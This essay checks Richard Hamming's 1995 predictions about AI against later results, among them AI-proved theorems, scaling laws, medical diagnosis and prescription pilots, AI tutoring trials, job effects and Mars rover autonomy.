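About Go, Hamming said only that its rules are simple and that it remained hard to program well. He did not predict when that would change. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, using neural networks to judge which moves were worth examining. Searching large numbers of moves had not been enough on its own. Its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, much like Arthur Samuel's far older checkers program, which Hamming admired. Samuel's program played perhaps ten games against a copy of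 itself that had slightly different weights for things like control of the centre, then kept the winner's weights for the next round.

### An important new theorem

Hamming knew of programs that proved old theorems. One proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Most students would draw a line down the middle, but the program compared triangle ABC with its own mirror image CBA. The sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. The proof surprised the people who wrote the program, though Hamming found it in a footnote in his copy of Euclid.

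In 1996, a program by William McCune produced a new theorem by proving the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Few mathematicians would call that result important in the way Simon and Newell probably intended, but the results of 2026 clearly are. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. Of these results, 63% are full solutions and 42% have a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

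One of the October results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems stay hard even if an approximate answer will do. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reaction that the paper was horribly written and its central construction was "completely new" and bizarre. Such a construction seems to involve more than the volume of computation Hamming saw in chess programs.

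Then on 23 November both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. There is an efficient way to compute the determinant, and Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for an n × n table the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker bound but the same conclusion.

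Whether a computer did all this by itself depends on the result. Marcus argues that AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge, which seems a fair reason not to credit the computer alone. But Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent. Simon and Newell's prediction can be correct even if the Riemann proof doesn't count.

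Others object that these proofs give people too little understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should provide insight to people. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to spend years reconstructing the ideas before they are satisfied. This is Hamming's distinction between volume and insight, and it matters to the purpose of mathematics. But it doesn't make his forecast correct, because Simon and Newell predicted only that there would be a proof.

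Hamming had foreseen some of the resistance. He thought that whenever a program passed a test of learning or creativity, many people would then decide that the test had only needed a mechanical procedure. In his lecture of 7 April 1995, he attributed much of this resistance to ego, because people dislike feeling inferior to machines they have built. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of the same habit of discounting tests once machines pass them, which he calls a "neverending shell game".

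### How wrong the leaders were

Hamming's account of AI's leaders was too sweeping even for its time. Some had been reckless. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. But Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate the hype of the period. A 1970 magazine article attributed to Minsky a much-quoted prediction of human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied making it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years. The largest and most cautious group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50, and nothing that had happened by 1995 contradicted them.

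The broader predictions are harder to score than those about chess or theorems. Simon and Newell also expected machines eventually to handle every kind of problem people had applied their minds to. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), computing was still far from that in April 2020. In 2026 a language model will attempt almost any problem that can be written down, though with uneven reliability. Good's machine, which would far surpass every human in every intellectual activity, has not arrived. Hamming may still be right about the most ambitious predictions, but his students probably have several decades left to live, and he was wrong to think that so little would come true in their lifetimes.

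### Size or program

Hamming considered what might prove him wrong. He noted that single molecules show no friction, but large structures made of them do. In the same way, enough small parts that cannot think might produce thinking, which would then be "just an artifact of largeness". He said nobody could flatly deny this, because nobody knew what thinking was.

Hamming leaned towards the view that the problem was writing the program. People had often blamed failures on the machine being too small or too slow, and he was plainly suspicious of that excuse. The record of rule-based AI gave him some reason to be. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver started from about five general rules. When that failed, researchers tried 50 a decade later, then 500, then 5,000. The larger systems had some spectacular successes and some clear failures, and nobody could predict which.

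Neural networks have responded to size much better than lists of rules did. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's prediction error (its loss, L) falls as the number of adjustable parameters N grows, given enough data and training:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a fall of 16%. This relationship held over several orders of magnitude, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. Performance also depended on the amount of training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) used the same amount of computing to train a network a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, and the smaller network did better.

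Hamming's friction analogy suggests that abilities might appear suddenly, and a smooth fall in loss doesn't settle whether they do. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, which included arithmetic, performance stayed near chance and then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. If a model must get ten symbols right in a row, each with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^10, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at p = 0.8 and 60% at p = 0.95. Steady improvement on each symbol therefore looks like a sudden gain when only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, many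 of the jumps disappeared.

That explanation works well for many of the original examples but perhaps not for all. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. The dispute was still not fully settled in 2026. It matters less for Hamming's question, because a large enough system can do something useful that a small one cannot, whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually. For example, a user who needs a complete proof gets nothing from one that is 90% correct.

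By then, size meant both a model's number of parameters and how much computing it used on a single question. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

Hamming's preference for the program is still partly supported by the evidence. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012, but that growth in computing had contributed even more to progress. The two contributions are hard to separate, however. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributed most of the gain in efficiency to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer,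 whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Someone who had the right program in 1995 might therefore have seen little reason to prefer it on the small machines of the time.

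## Medicine, teaching and jobs

Hamming gave his students a list of reasons why machines would take over human work, and told them he would repeat it often. He said computers are cheaper, faster, more accurate and more reliable than people. They can make the constant corrections that keep an unstable aircraft in the air, and they take in and put out far more information. They never get bored, which he called "an overwhelming advantage". A new program retrains them at once, whereas people first have to unlearn the old way. They can work in space or under water, and they have no pensions, squabbles or egos. He left out humans' advantages because he assumed that almost every student was already thinking of them.

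Hamming's list of machines' advantages fits the rule-following programs of 1995 better than language models. A language model can give a fluent wrong answer, and a different answer the next time, so users can't assume it is accurate or reliable. Retraining a large model can also take months. But language models still have the advantages of cost, speed and freedom from boredom, which matter most where people do the same thing hundreds of times a day.

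Hamming expected machines to do a somewhat different job from the people they replaced. His principle of the equivalent product was that engineers should work out what a job is for and design a new way of doing it, because copying the manual version rarely works. One of his examples was using robots on a warship. A sailor can step over things that have fallen on the deck, but this is difficult for a robot, especially when the ship is moving violently. Hamming suggested hanging the robots from rails on the ceiling instead.

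### What would slow the machines down

Hamming's view that people and institutions would limit the future more than technology would still has supporters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat this delay as a problem to work on and ask whether drug testing could also become faster.

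Some of the slowness is sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that has bought such a tool has good reason to be careful with the next product.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects capability to matter more. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Kapoor and colleagues link to the essay as an example of a view that often ignores organizational and regulatory bottlenecks. This is a little unfair, because Amodei accepted that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would hold AI back at first. He thought intelligence would overcome most of these obstacles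 over time, so the disagreement is mainly about how long they will last. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, he has since estimated that "powerful AI" is only one or two years away.

### A doctor between the patient and the machine

The most detailed of these forecasts was about medicine. Hamming thought machines could probably diagnose better than the average doctor in the long run. He compared them with the average doctor because the best doctors can treat only a few people. A doctor may never have seen a rare disease, but a program can store every known disease and adjust their probabilities during an epidemic.

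He nevertheless predicted that a human doctor would stand between the patient and the machine "for a long time", for legal reasons. If a doctor makes a mistake after taking reasonable care, the doctor is not liable. If a machine makes a mistake, the patient could try to sue the programmer, the experts who supplied the rules or the people who put the rules in order. Hamming thought the patient's case would also be easier to prove, because someone could find the error by analysing the program.

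In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either the language model GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

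This supports Hamming's opinion of the average doctor, even though GPT-4 is much weaker than the models of 2026. It also suggests that keeping a doctor in charge can lose some of the machine's benefit. But the cases were tidy written summaries, so the model did not have to examine a patient or decide what to ask. The blogger Dave thought Hamming had underestimated this messy part of medicine.

A much larger trial, Sweden's MASAI, tested software on real patients. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, software first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer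 readings. The women in the software group also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), which suggests that doing fewer readings did not lead radiologists to miss more tumours. This is close to what Hamming predicted, including that the job would be redesigned and that a doctor would still make the decision.

Software had already replaced the doctor in one narrow kind of diagnosis. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The liability obstacle Hamming described was real, but a company could remove it by accepting liability for its software's errors, as IDx-DR's maker said it would.

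His point about proof has held up less well. He imagined a program made of written rules, in which an investigator could find the faulty rule. A neural network contains billions of numbers adjusted during training, and usually nobody can identify which ones caused a wrong diagnosis. A patient's lawyer would have to rely on other evidence, such as a record of what the patient told the software.

### Prescriptions without a signature

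Hamming also doubted that patients using diagnostic programs would be able to get drugs "without a human doctor to sign the order". In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce calls it the first state-approved program of its kind in the country in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials had to waive legal requirements to allow it, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

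The patient proves their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their medical history, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to a doctor. The system covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. In the first phase, however, a doctor must approve every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still approving every renewal in July, although Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

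TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. So in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), the system would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted more information first. The doctors also considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

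These figures don't establish that the system is safe without a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

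The dispute over the program also fits Hamming's forecast. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the program. Hamming had remarked that sellers of software disclaim any responsibility for it. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

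The same officials pointed out that a signature had never been required in every case. Utah pharmacists could already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. Renewing a prescription is also a smaller step than issuing a new one, but Utah took the larger step in October 2026. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatment after a questionnaire and a face scan. Two doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews them afterwards. Nolla needs the state's written approval to move to that stage, and its system must first agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm.

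Hamming's doubt about computers prescribing was justified for about thirty years, and in 2026 they still don't prescribe in ordinary practice. He was also right that the law would be an obstacle, since Utah had to waive its rules before the software could prescribe. But he may have overestimated how hard the legal barriers would be to remove. Utah needed only an agreement with a company to make an exception, and it did so before anyone had run a large trial of the system.

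### Drill, education and attention

Hamming was more sceptical about teaching. He had little doubt that a machine could teach the multiplication tables better than a teacher, since a simple program can notice that a child has trouble with sevens and give more practice with them. Flight simulators trained pilots very well because much of flying, like reciting the tables, is a conditioned response. But he doubted that computers could do much for higher education, because nobody could define an educated person. He assumed that laptops would be "universally available" by 2020. That was nearly right for students in rich countries, although only about three quarters of American adults owned a laptop or desktop computer around then, according to the Pew Research Center. More of them owned smartphones, which Hamming did not mention.

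Hamming distrusted almost all the evidence for new teaching methods because of the Hawthorne effect, named after a Western Electric factory. In his telling, productivity there rose when psychologists painted the walls, rose again when they softened the lighting, and still rose when one of them secretly reversed a change. The workers were apparently responding to the attention. Hamming argued that pupils who think a new method is for their benefit will also do better, whatever the method is. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, reexamined the original lighting data and found that the famous pattern was fictional, with at most some subtler signs of an effect. Hamming's warning is still reasonable, but his main example is not good evidence for it.

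*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports the kind of trial Hamming would have questioned. In it, 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class, half starting with the tutor and half with the class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. Differences in ability cannot explain the result, because every student tried both methods. But the students knew which method was new, and two lessons are too few for the novelty to wear off.

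Hamming had a similar objection to PLATO, an early computer teaching system at the University of Illinois. A friend who ran it told him that it put students about 10% ahead. Hamming asked whether students gained 10% once or another 10% in each successive course, and the friend didn't know. The difference is large, since a 10% gain compounded over eight courses more than doubles the total. The Harvard trial leaves that question open too.

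In the more informative trial, a popular kind of AI help did harm. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam taken without help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the book group.

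The Hawthorne effect can't easily explain this, because both AI groups got something new and only one of them did worse. The result also fits a comparison Hamming made to a dean who wanted to make courses easier. He said he was teaching weightlifting, and that more students could meet a 250-pound requirement to graduate if they were allowed to lift 125 pounds twice. Pupils who let a chatbot solve their exercises likewise get less training, even though their practice scores go up.

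Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review that found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect among 1,686 papers. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work, but neither approach helped consistently. Even those 52 studies may not meet Hamming's standard. He wanted teaching experiments to be double-blind, like drug trials, so that neither the pupils nor the people measuring the results know who got the new treatment. Pupils would almost certainly notice that they were using a chatbot. Researchers could still come closer to his standard by giving the comparison group an equally novel tool, not telling examiners which group each pupil was in, and testing everyone again a year later.

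### Routine jobs and coal miners

Hamming expected machines to take over routine jobs, leaving people free for "more humane jobs". He thought it was hopeless to work out whether computers had destroyed or created more jobs, but that lower-level jobs were clearly disappearing and higher-level ones appearing. He worried that many people could do little more than routine work, and he called the belief that most of them could train for higher-level jobs "a hope without any real evidence". He had long said publicly that he doubted many coal miners could become useful programmers.

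Research on the decades before 2020 supports Hamming on routine work. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, found that computers replaced people in tasks with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and made people more productive at solving problems and dealing with others. But routine jobs such as bookkeeping and factory work often pay more than cleaning and care work, which are harder to automate. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, found that the share of American working hours in service jobs rose by 30% between 1980 and 2005. Much of the lost work had been in middle-wage jobs, so Hamming was wrong to expect the losses mainly among the lowest-paid.

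His doubt about miners got a small test in Kentucky in 2015, when a new software company called Bit Source advertised for former coal workers to train as programmers. More than 900 people applied and it hired 11. This shows that some miners can learn to program, but the company had few places and chose the most promising applicants, so we can't tell how many of the others could have learned. There is better evidence that retraining in general has some value. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) estimated that a year at a community college raised the long-term earnings of workers who had lost their jobs by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Those gains are useful, but far too small to suggest that retraining turns most displaced workers into professionals.

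Studies of AI and jobs published in 2026 seem to disagree. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

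These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. If a firm keeps its staff but stops hiring beginners, its youth hiring falls long before its headcount changes much. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline, since a weak economy also hits new applicants first. All three studies are consistent with AI having a modest effect on beginners and little effect so far on everyone else.

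If that is right, AI has reached some of the work Hamming thought was safer. Programming was his example of a job too demanding for many displaced workers, and AI agents now write much of the code at some companies. He also worried that computers would deprive junior managers of practice at making decisions. Firms that stop hiring junior programmers could create the same problem, because they will eventually need senior ones.

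Hamming told his students that their own jobs would usually require judgment, and this part of the forecast has held up better. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The work that remains hard for AI is therefore part of many skilled jobs, and a person may need to spend years on the more routine part before becoming good at it.

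### A vehicle on Mars

Hamming used a vehicle exploring Mars to show why machines need some intelligence. A signal to Earth and back could take 20 minutes or more, so if the ground fell away under its front wheels, the vehicle would have to react without waiting for instructions. NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, landed in July 1997 and could avoid some obstacles on its own. Verma and colleagues (2023) reported in *Autonomous Robotics Is Driving Perseverance Rover's Progress on Mars* that the later rover Perseverance used autonomous navigation for 88% of the 17.7 km it drove in its first Martian year. People on Earth still choose where it should go. Perseverance's top speed is only about 4 cm a second, so it can usually stop and wait for instructions when something unexpected happens, and it rarely needs the quick reactions Hamming had in mind.
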